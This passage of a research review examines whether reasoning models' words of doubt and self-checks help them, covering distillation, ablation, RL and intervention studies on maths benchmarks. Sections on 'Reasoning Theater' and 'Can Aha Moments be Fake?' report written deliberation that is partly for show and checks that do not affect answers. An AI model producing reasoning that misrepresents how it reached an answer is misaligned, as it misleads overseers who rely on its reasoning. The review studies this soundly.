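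A model's uncertainty can affect later tokens even if the model doesn't write it down. When computing a token, the model uses its internal activations at earlier positions as well as the text so far, and those activations can carry information that the words don't express. The related claim that uncertainty must be written down to have any effect, because each new token depends only on the text, is therefore too strong.

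### Installing and removing the habit with 800 examples

Kim and colleagues then trained the habit out of five models. Each model solved problems under an instruction to proceed without expressing doubt, and they fine-tuned it on 800 of the resulting traces, all with right answers. The model was its own teacher here, as in context distillation. They tested the models on AIME24, two papers from a demanding American school competition with 30 problems in all:

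| Model | Before, % | After, % | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 4 → 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 5 → 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 5 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | 50.0 | 30.0 | 15 → 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 32B | 80.0 | 43.3 | 24 → 13 |

All five got worse, which is some evidence, but the first three differences amount to only two to four problems on a single attempt at the test. The largest difference, for the 32B model, is also less reliable because the model's score depended heavily on how much randomness it used in choosing tokens. Before retraining, it scored 80.0% at the best of three settings and 50.0% with no randomness. Kim and colleagues mostly used no randomness for single attempts. If they tested the retrained model that way, the like-for-like fall is from 50.0% to 43.3%, or two problems.

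The choice of training problems may also have contributed. The traces covered only problems that the model could solve without voicing doubt, so they contained no examples of what to do after a mistake.

For the opposite experiment, they fine-tuned models on LIMO-v2, a public set of 800 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models, in which "Wait" appears an average of 77 times per response. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base all improved, solving up to 2.6 times as many problems as before. For a model that originally solved 5 out of 30, as both Qwen3 models did, that would mean solving 13. Differences in randomness don't explain this gain, because the original models' scores came from the better of two settings, while the fine-tuned models always ran without randomness.

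Kim and colleagues argue that 800 examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the training must have changed the models' habits. That seems right, but the traces contain habits besides doubt, such as trying several methods and working at length. Separating their effects requires experiments that change the content of the traces and keep everything else the same.

The same 800 traces made other models of similar size and starting accuracy much worse. Before training, the models that later improved gave words of doubt such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" lower probabilities than most other words, but the words were still plausible. For the models that got worse, these words were far outside their normal output. The training seems to strengthen a habit the model already has in weak form. But a model for which "Wait" is very unlikely may also give low probabilities to the rest of the reasoning,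 so the low probability of the words of doubt could be a symptom of a general mismatch between student and teacher.

A better-measured experiment supports the central claim. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, including the roughly 15% of solutions that were wrong. The model's AIME24 score, averaged over 32 runs, rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. It also began to use words like "wait" and "maybe" often, which the base model hardly did, and its pattern of use was close to R1's.

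Hu, Lu and colleagues then blocked the student from writing these words, along with others such as "but" and "me". The score fell to 50.3%, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, the score fell only from 93.8% to 91.7%. But the model still expressed doubt. By GPT-4o's count, passages in which it reflected on its own reasoning fell only from 7.6 to 4.6 per response, and it sometimes switched to Chinese to question its work. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine such words in two other students of DeepSeek-R1, performance fell by around 10%, and the models wrote "hold on" in place of "wait". These students had evidently learned more than a list of words. Since neither experiment eliminated doubt, and "but" has many other uses, we can't tell from these falls how much of the improvement came from the doubt itself.

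### More reflection and worse answers

In other experiments, models learned to reflect on their work but became less accurate. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems. After 8,000 examples, the Qwen models reflected on their work in about 75% of responses, up from under 5%. On average across three mathematics benchmarks, Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell from 50% to 45%.

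The larger models recovered with more data. Qwen2.5 14B was well above its original score after 16,000 examples, and the 1.5B version was slightly above its own after 32,000. Two of the smallest models were still below their original scores after 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5 0.5B had dropped from 14% to 11%, and Gemma 3 1B from 24% to 15%.

Luo and colleagues blame accumulated errors, because a longer response has more steps that can go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 50-step solution has a 61% chance of being error-free, and a 300-step solution has only a 5% chance. But self-checks are supposed to catch errors before they accumulate. If responses become longer, contain more checks and are right less often, many of the checks must be failing.

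One of their examples shows how. The task was to compute

$$(14 \times 21 \times 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) - 11 + 59 + 71 + 60$$

Qwen2.5 3B originally gave the right answer, 11,440, in a few lines. After training on 8,000 traces, it calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290, which is 10 too low. It then repeatedly questioned a later step, 11,370 + 60, though it eventually got that sum right. Whenever it returned to the earlier step, it made the same mistake, and once it marked the result "Correct". It also tried adding the last three numbers first, made a new mistake, noticed that the totals disagreed and rejected the method. After more than 5,000 tokens it answered 11,430. The model had learned to voice doubt and recheck its work, but it doubted the wrong step and repeated its original error when checking. A version trained on 64,000 traces also rechecked its work many times, and answered correctly.

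Different starting points may help explain why 800 traces helped models of 7 to 14 billion parameters when 8,000 harmed models of the same size. Most of the models that improved in Kim and colleagues' study were raw base models, whereas Luo and colleagues began with models that already wrote good short solutions and so had more performance to lose. Some of the harm may also come from the training settings. Luo and colleagues updated the weights after every 8 examples with the smallest dataset and after every 128 with the largest, at the same learning rate, which makes training on the small set noisier. They also capped responses at 16,384 tokens, so a model that was still voicing doubts at that limit would have given no answer.

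*Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls that failure "formalistic long-time thinking", in which a small model reproduces the pattern of long reasoning without its logic. In one case, a model asked to translate a short Chinese greeting produced an acceptable translation, wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively", and never gave a final answer. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on traces from QwQ, a larger reasoning model, lowered its score on MATH500 from 47.0% to 44.0% and its score for following instructions in English from 76.2% to 31.6%. The harm was therefore greatest on tasks that need little reasoning, where the model had less to find by checking its work.

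Yin and colleagues got better results from traces they built themselves. They had Qwen and Llama models write solutions in stages and compared each answer with the known one. If it was wrong, another model received the cue "Wait! something is wrong, let's think again" and continued from there. Doubt in these traces therefore tended to follow real errors. Llama fine-tuned on these traces scored 51.4% on MATH500 and 76.6% on English instructions. This is consistent with students learning better from well-timed doubt, but the two sets of traces also came from different models and were built differently.

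The most extreme failures came when Yin and colleagues further trained the improved Llama on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The share of runs that ended without a usable answer rose from 5.4% to 31.8% on MATH500 and from 1.7% to 90.9% on English instructions. Imitation alone had not caused failures on this scale, and mixing the original imitation objective back in, along with other changes, undid most of the increase.

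Adding examples of a reasoning model's traces to a prompt can make another model reason more like it without consistently improving accuracy. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a reasoning trace as moves between partial solutions, where each move is a calculation, a verification or a return to an earlier point. It compares models by how often one kind of move follows another, with a score of 1 for identical patterns. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.77 for similarity to DeepSeek-R1, and a student of the same size trained on R1's traces scored 0.88. But the share of attempted solutions that were right was no higher for the student. Putting up to three of R1's traces in the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made their moves more like R1's, with no consistent gain in accuracy. The score doesn't measure whether checks come at the right moment, so a student could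 score well with badly timed checks.

Zeng and colleagues also found that reasoning models solved more puzzles than their ordinary counterparts in the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24. Each attempt was about as likely to be right as an ordinary model's, but the reasoning models made more attempts, and more varied ones. A habit of doubt could therefore raise accuracy just by making a model try again, even if it can't locate the error. This works best when a right answer is easy to recognise, as it is in this game.

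### Whether students put their effort where it is needed

Kim and colleagues found some evidence that models express more doubt on harder problems. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used more words of doubt on harder benchmarks, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait" 75% more often on AIME24 than the 14-billion-parameter one. But both patterns may partly reflect length, since responses were longer on hard benchmarks and from small models.

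Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the length of a model's reasoning on individual problems with the time people needed for the same problems, which covered arithmetic, logic and everyday judgements about causes. Their paper, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, takes the first phrase of its title from a Chinese story about someone who copies the way people walk in another city and forgets how to walk. The correlation between reasoning length and human time averaged 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for six students trained on its traces, and 0.53 for instruction-tuned models from the same families that had not learned from R1. The students were still more accurate than those instruction-tuned models, at 90.0% compared with 85.7%.

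Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the students copied R1's length but not its sense of when length is useful. They add that a student multiplies its usual length by about 2.44 however hard the problem is. The second claim doesn't fit the first. The correlations use the logarithm of length, and multiplying every length by the same number only adds a constant to each logarithm, so a student that did only this would have kept its correlation of 0.53. The figure of 2.44 comes from each model's average tokens divided by its accuracy, so it doesn't show how length changes from one problem to the next.

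Human response times are also an imperfect standard, because a problem that people find easy can be hard for a small model. Comparing the students with their teacher, R1, partly avoids this mismatch. Within each type of task, the students' effort correlated with R1's at 0.32 on average, against 0.39 for the models that had not learned from R1. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), but there is no sign that imitating R1's traces brought the students closer to R1 in how they distributed their effort. Length isn't the same as doubt, though long traces of this kind consist partly of doubts and checks.

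### Better answers with less reliable steps

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can improve a model's answers and calibration while its written reasoning gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's reasoning about medical exam questions. The fine-tuned model answered 1,273 new questions 64 times each, and its most frequent answer to each question counted as its final answer. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.096 to 0.034.

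They also had another model, Kimi-K2.6, check one response to each question for factual errors, one step at a time. They instructed it to ignore tone and expressions of confidence. Among the steps it gave a verdict on, the share with an error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's share was 17.3%.

The percentages depend on the judge. One smaller model, which declined to judge most steps, found a rise from 9.7% to 17.3%. But every judge found an increase, and so did a clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. Even when both versions had chosen the right answer, the error rate rose from 22.1% before training to 37.5% after. A developer who keeps only traces with right answers, a common way to select training data, would therefore keep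 many false claims.

The two results are compatible because an answer is a single choice among a few options, while the reasoning contains many claims that the choice doesn't test. Training turned 159 wrong majority answers into right ones. In 123 of those cases, the right option had already been the original model's second most frequent choice, so a small shift was enough to change the outcome. The student learned to write explanations like the teacher's without the medical knowledge behind them, much as one would expect from Schulman's argument.

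The effect was smaller in larger students. For Qwen3-14B, the error rate rose from 31.5% to 37.9%. The effect did not appear on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with short explanations closely tied to the answer. Mistral 7B, which began with only 48.6% of the medical questions right, improved to 67.6%, and its step errors fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues infer that the risk is greatest when a student can imitate an expert's explanation but doesn't know enough to get each claim right.

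The student's expressions of doubt gave little warning of its higher error rate. After training, it went back to correct itself slightly more often (8.2% of steps, up from 6.8%), but the correcting steps contained more errors. Its hedging rate hardly rose, from 0.40 to 0.42, even though it made more errors. Hedges were still informative within a response, since a hedged step was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, both before and after training. If the hedging rates are shares of steps, about 21% of the unhedged steps were wrong before training and about 41% after it, so a reader who checked only the hedged steps would miss errors in the others about twice as often.

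## Experiments that alter the demonstrations

A reasoning trace contains calculations, words of doubt, returns to earlier steps and a final answer, and a student model that imitates it learns from all of them at once. To find out which features matter, researchers make several versions of the same traces, each with one feature changed, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on each version. For example, a trace might contain an attempt to solve an equation, the words "Wait, I dropped a minus sign", a second attempt and the answer 12. One version might end in 15 instead, one might omit the word "Wait", and one might put the correction before the mistake. If a student learns as much from an altered version as from the original, the changed feature contributed little.

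Experiments that alter the demonstrations can identify what the examples need to contain, but they can't show by themselves whether the student's checks catch its errors, because a student can also raise its score by making fewer initial errors.

### Wrong content and broken order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with 4,618 traces of the reasoning model QwQ correctly solving mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the original traces and on many altered versions.

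Li, Cao and colleagues changed the content of the steps in some versions. They replaced digits with random ones, removed keywords such as "wait" and "let me think again", or substituted the same number of traces that had reached a wrong answer. In other versions, they changed the structure. A second model split each trace into steps wherever it contained backtracking, a check or a change of approach. The researchers then deleted steps, shuffled them or replaced them with steps from other problems, but kept the final written solution intact.

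| Training traces | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, % | AIME24 problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 | 5 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 | 12 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 9 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 9 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | 0 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 | 10 |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 10 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 7 |
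| A third of steps deleted | 62.3 | 7 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 4 |
| A third of steps from other problems | 63.7 | 10 |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 | 3 |

The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7%, but the model's four scores average 54.2%. Small differences in the table may be noise. For example, removing 20% of the keywords gave a lower score (62.3%) than removing all of them, and removing half gave 65.9%.

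The results don't support the sharp contrast in the paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content doesn't. Randomising every digit did far more harm than any change to the structure, and altering a third of the steps did about as much harm as using wrong answers. The amount of damage seems to matter as much as the kind. When 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% unchanged and 7% by chance), compared with 7% for each wrong digit. A student that learns these frequencies will still rank the right digit first. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the student can't learn which is right. Shuffling probably works in a similar way, because a sensible order is still common when only a third of the steps have moved. Traces with wrong answers may also be mostly sound, since a single mistake can make an answer wrong.

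The results for words of doubt are clearer. Students did well when their examples lacked these keywords, and badly when the keywords were in the wrong places. After training on traces with two-thirds of their steps deleted, the student used the keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored 53.5%, no better than before training. Its responses were shorter than those of the student trained on intact traces, which may explain part of that result. Shorter responses can't explain the effect of shuffling, which left responses long and full of keywords.

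More than 92% of the responses from students trained on shuffled traces opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Their training examples usually opened the same way. The traces had been split into steps where the reasoning changed course, so most steps began with such a phrase, and randomly shuffling a 13-step trace puts one of the last 12 steps first 92% of the time. Students trained on steps from other problems made similar mistakes, such as announcing a "Case 2" with no "Case 1". Through SFT, both groups learned to voice doubt wherever their examples did, whether or not it made sense.

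These findings are compatible with the performance losses that Kim and colleagues saw after training models on doubt-free traces. Those traces probably lacked rechecking as well as words of doubt, while the traces from which Li, Cao and colleagues removed the keywords still returned to earlier steps.

Returning to earlier steps isn't always worth copying either. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on the same set of about 500,000 problems. All four base models they tried did better when trained on gpt-oss's traces than on R1's, by about 5 percentage points for three of them and 21 for Llama 3.1 8B. R1 often jumped to a new idea without pursuing the last one far, and the models trained on its traces did the same.

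Deleting random steps from gpt-oss's traces badly hurt the students trained on them. Doing the same to R1's traces barely affected its students, and even helped them on some benchmarks, presumably because many of R1's steps were detours. Leaving out the R1 traces with the most frequent branching raised accuracy by 3.6% on average. The harm from deleting steps therefore depends on how much the teacher's reasoning relies on them.

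In the same study, "Wait", "Actually" and "Check" were among the tokens in gpt-oss's traces that Qwen3-8B predicted least well, even after training. This may be because several words would fit equally well at those points, but Qwen3-8B may also be unable to predict when gpt-oss is about to change course.

### Traces written to a template

If the form of a trace matters this much, a model that doesn't reason like R1 might be able to write useful traces by following a template. Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Style over Substance*. They prompted it to frame the problem, explore approaches, verify results and combine its findings, going back as often as necessary. They also gave it phrases to mark each shift in reasoning, such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" and "What if". They kept the traces with right answers, about 18,000, and compared them with an equal number from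 R1.

They made two more training sets. For one, GPT-4o-mini altered the template traces so that they led to wrong answers. The other contained only questions and answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 32B, with GPT-4o's scores for comparison. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and training | MATH500, % | AIME24, % | GPQA Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 76.8 | 16.7 | 49.0 |
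| Qwen, R1 traces | 89.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| Qwen, GPT-4o template traces | 83.4 | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, template traces with wrong answers | 80.2 | 26.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen, answers without traces | 78.8 | 20.0 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o, using the template | 81.2 | 16.7 | 55.1 |

The template traces produced most of the improvement that R1's traces did. The student solved 14 of the 30 AIME24 problems, while its teacher, GPT-4o, solved only 5 with the same template. The student can't have copied an ability that its teacher didn't show, so the traces probably got it to make better use of abilities it already had. Llama 2's gain from laying out school mathematics in steps was similar.

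The experiment doesn't isolate style, however, because GPT-4o's template traces also contained correct mathematics. Even in the versions with wrong answers, the reasoning was correct up to the answer. The training set without traces removed both the mathematics and the style. To isolate the template's effect, Lippmann and Yang would have needed to train another student on GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions to the same problems. They explicitly decline to claim that style alone improves reasoning.

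A comparison by Li, Cao and colleagues partly fills this gap. They trained the same Qwen model on short, ordinary solutions from a public collection, and its score on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Worked solutions alone are evidently not enough to raise the score. But those solutions differed from GPT-4o's in source and length as well as in their lack of doubt, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the template contributed.

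The wrong answers also lowered accuracy more here, from 14 AIME24 problems solved to 8, compared with a fall from 12 to 9 in the experiment with QwQ's traces. QwQ's wrong answers came from its own mistakes, so they still followed from the preceding steps. GPT-4o-mini's alterations may have taught the student to reach conclusions that its reasoning didn't support.

### Examples that prepare a model for reward

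The experiments so far used examples alone. Examples can also prepare a model for RL, and their correctness may then matter even less. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

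Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, both base models with 3 billion parameters, solved similarly few of the games at first. After 250 steps of the same RL, Qwen solved about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before RL, Qwen already checked results (verification) and abandoned failing approaches (backtracking) much more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore suspected that Llama showed these behaviors too rarely for RL to strengthen them.

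They tested this by fine-tuning the models on 1,000 solutions before RL, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to show chosen behaviours. When its examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance after RL. As a control, they primed Llama on empty reasoning or on strings of placeholder tokens as long as the real solutions. Its performance stayed at about 30–35%, so having room to write more didn't explain the gain.

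Llama improved just as much when every priming solution was wrong. The examples made Llama backtrack and check often enough that, during the RL that followed, some attempts reached right answers by doing so. RL then strengthened those attempts, because nearly all of its reward was for right answers. The result therefore doesn't mean that a model can learn to play Countdown from wrong solutions alone.

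When the examples contained four behaviours, RL also changed how often the model used them, increasing backtracking and verification but reducing subgoal setting and working backwards from the target. Unprimed Qwen stopped putting some of its checks into words. Earlier in training it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of checking phrases would have fallen even though the model was still searching.

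Because all the priming examples came from Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues also tested more general material by pretraining Llama further on mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours, rewritten as worked reasoning. After RL on Countdown, this Llama also performed about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on pages with little of the behaviours improved only slightly. Llama can therefore learn the behaviours from material other than Countdown, though the experiment tested their benefit only on that game.

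The best amount of backtracking to demonstrate depends on the task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* They generated examples with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound step, then fine-tuned models on the examples and applied RL. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, a set of pattern puzzles.

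| Wrong turns per example | Arc-1D, % | Countdown, % | Sudoku, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1 | 38.6 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 59.4 | 20.8 |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 89.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 91.4 | 31.4 | 28.0 |

The best amount of self-correction to demonstrate depended on the task. Examples without mistakes worked best for Arc-1D, and examples with one wrong turn worked best for Countdown. Sudoku, which has far more possible moves, needed about five. The Sudoku figure is uncertain because training was unstable. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 28.9% after examples with five wrong turns but zero after examples with one or ten.

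Showing mistakes also has a drawback, because a model that imitates a correction must first imitate the error. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained very small models from scratch on the full record of a search program's attempts at Countdown, including dead ends. These models tended to make more mistakes on the problems where the program had made more. Given equal computation, models trained only on the successful paths beat the backtracking models on Countdown but lost to them on Sudoku.

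That comparison favoured the second model, which made several independent attempts and succeeded if any was right, so it didn't have to recognise the right answer itself. Qin and colleagues got a more informative result when they applied RL to the backtracking model on Countdown. It then solved nearly 70% of the test games, compared with 57% for the search program it had learned to imitate. With RL, the model could find a better way of searching than the one in its demonstrations.

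### More reflection and better first answers

Accuracy alone can't show whether a student model benefits from rechecking an answer or from getting it right the first time. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) separated the two by having a language model mark every possible answer in a trace, then counting everything after the first one as reflection. Human reviewers checked 426 of the marked answers and judged 94% of them correctly identified.

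Across eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The share of reflections that correct an answer can make reflection look less useful than it is, because most answers need no correction. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first, checks every answer five times and fixes 3 of its 20 errors, only 3 of its 500 checks correct an answer, but it has removed 15% of its errors. The measure also leaves out any doubt that arises before the first answer. If a model notices an impossible negative length halfway through its calculation and recovers, that counts as a correct first answer, not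 as a correction.

The benefit of reflections looks larger when measured as a share of errors removed. Kang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning once a detector found a possible answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. If the detector stopped the reasoning at the right points, further reasoning had been removing about a fifth of the model's errors. Allowing more reflection on problems that seemed likely to need it reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

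To find out what reflections do as training material, Kang and colleagues took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, making one training set for each cutoff, and had the original model write a brief conclusion to each cut trace. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set. Because traces with more reflection are longer, the researchers gave every set the same total of 28 million tokens. As a result, the set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 problems and the set cut at the sixth 3,405.

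Students of the longer traces were 4.05 points more accurate on average, even though they were trained on half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3, although these students wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response.

Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show the student several ways to solve a problem, which helps it solve new ones. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Some reflections only repeat a calculation, and the repetition might help the student learn it. Alternatively, students might learn to check themselves earlier, before stating any answer. However, students trained on longer traces used about as many tokens as the others to reach a first answer, which counts against this last explanation. Comparing reflections that try a new method with ones that repeat the old method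 would help decide between the first two.

The cutting experiment couldn't have taught much about correcting wrong answers, because its traces had to be right wherever they were cut, including at the first answer. Their reflections therefore only confirmed answers that were already right. Kang and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems, each of which had a trace where the model corrected an earlier wrong answer and another where every answer was right. They varied the share of problems for which they used the trace with a correction, then measured how often a student's next answer was right when its current one was wrong.

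| Share of traces with a correction | Llama, wrong answers fixed at the next attempt | Llama, accuracy | Qwen, wrong answers fixed at the next attempt | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Examples of successful correction made no visible difference. With every mixture of examples, the students fixed a wrong answer on the next attempt only about one time in 20. This is the most direct evidence here that imitating self-correction doesn't teach it, but the test has two weaknesses. A trace needed only one correction to count as an example of successful correction, so most of its text could still be ordinary reasoning and confirmation. SFT also trained the students to write the initial wrong answers, which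 might have offset any benefit from the corrections.

RL didn't do much better at improving reflection in the two cases that Kang and colleagues examined. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The training rewarded right answers however the model reached them, so a model could increase its reward just by making fewer mistakes.

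Almost all of these experiments use mathematics or puzzles, where a model can often check an answer by calculating it again or comparing it with a target. A model that misremembers a date has no such check, and rereading its answer gives it no new evidence. Even in mathematics, changing the training examples can't show whether a particular check affects the answer. Testing that requires changing the check itself while the model is reasoning.

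## Tests of whether self-checks change the answer

Suppose a model solves an equation, gets 12 and writes "Let me check: 3 × 12 + 4 = 40, which is right." To test whether the check affects the answer, a researcher can change it to 3 × 14 + 4 = 46, cut off the rest of the trace and make the model answer immediately. If the model gives 12 the same probability as before, the check contributed little. But the earlier working may already have determined the answer, so the researcher also changes the numbers in that working and tests whether an intact check can still lead the model to 12.

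Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combine the two tests in a True-Thinking Score (TTS):

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|a_1 - a_0| + |b_1 - b_0|\bigr)$$

Here *a*₁ is the model's confidence in its final answer when both the step and the earlier working are intact, and *a*₀ is its confidence when only the step is altered. The values *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the corresponding figures when the earlier working is altered. If altering a self-check step lowers confidence from 0.98 to 0.96 with the earlier working intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 with it altered, the score is (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. Steps that affect the answer count as true thinking, and steps that score close to zero count as decorative. The score measures only the size of the change, so a step that misleads the model can score as high as one that helps it.

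### Decorative checks

One of their examples asks for a simpler form of

$$\frac{\sec x}{\sin x} - \frac{\sin x}{\cos x}$$

Nemotron3-Nano, an open model from Nvidia, put both terms over a common denominator and correctly got cot *x*. It then wrote "Check:" and repeated the algebra. The researchers altered this check so that it started from 4/(cos *x* sin *x*) instead of 1/(cos *x* sin *x*) and ended with the wrong power of the cosine. The model's confidence in cot *x* changed by 6.4 × 10⁻¹². When they also altered the earlier working, it changed by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

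It is sensible for a model to ignore a garbled check when the derivation before it is sound. The second figure is more informative because only the check contained sound algebra in that case, and garbling it still made no difference. Perhaps the model could get the answer directly from the question and needed neither the derivation nor the check.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested eleven open models, with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super. Most of these steps were ordinary calculations, so steps other than self-checks can also be decorative. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron3-Super's accuracy.

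The score is a less fair measure of sentences that express doubt than of sentences that calculate or carry out a check. It depends on the answer the model gives immediately after the step, but a sentence like "Wait, let me verify that" can help only through what the model writes next. The researchers delete such a sentence because it has no numbers to alter, and the deletion will rarely change the immediate answer.

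In a further experiment, the researchers altered the earlier working so that it led to a wrong answer, but left a correct check in place. They kept only the cases where the model still gave the wrong answer, then steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it processed the check. The vector was the average difference between the activations at high-scoring steps and those at steps that scored zero. At the layer where steering worked best, it produced the right answer in up to about 51% of cases, so in those cases the model could use its own check but did not do so by default. Because the experiment included only failures, this figure doesn't measure how often models ignore a correct check.

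The vector does seem to affect whether a model uses a step. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 followed a planted error 55.0% of the time with the vector, against 4.0% with a random vector. The evidence for the reverse effect is weaker. When the vector was subtracted, a Llama student recovered from a planted error in 54.2% of cases on MATH, against 47.9% with a random vector.

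### Changes of mind in reward-trained models

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied models that they had trained with RL themselves. They collected over a million reasoning traces at many stages of training, and GPT-4o marked those in which the model dropped one strategy for another after a cue such as "wait". Only 6.31% of traces contained such a change of mind. On mathematics problems, those traces were much less accurate than the rest:

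| Model | Traces with a change of mind | Accuracy without one | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after RL | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after RL | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after RL | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

The paper's pooled figures for the smallest model look even worse, with 2.57% accuracy when it changed its mind and 16.44% when it didn't, but they include Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved and on which it changed its mind most often.

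d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that these changes of mind are symptoms of instability and not a means of self-correction. The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Models change course more often on problems they find hard, and when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the smallest model's deficit shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3. Even on a single problem, a model is more likely to change its mind when an attempt is going badly. Smoke alarms also go off mostly in buildings with a fire, and nobody concludes that they cause the damage.

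Results are more favourable for two larger models trained with RL, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through a trace. On the broad MMLU exam, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it, which means much of the later deliberation was for show. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probes' accuracy rose gradually during the reasoning.

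Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also found a large shift in the model's leaning. This is good evidence that the doubts these models express accompany real uncertainty. However, this pattern holds for whole responses, and the results were inconsistent on whether the words and the shift came at the same step. The words could therefore cause the shift, reflect it or merely accompany it.

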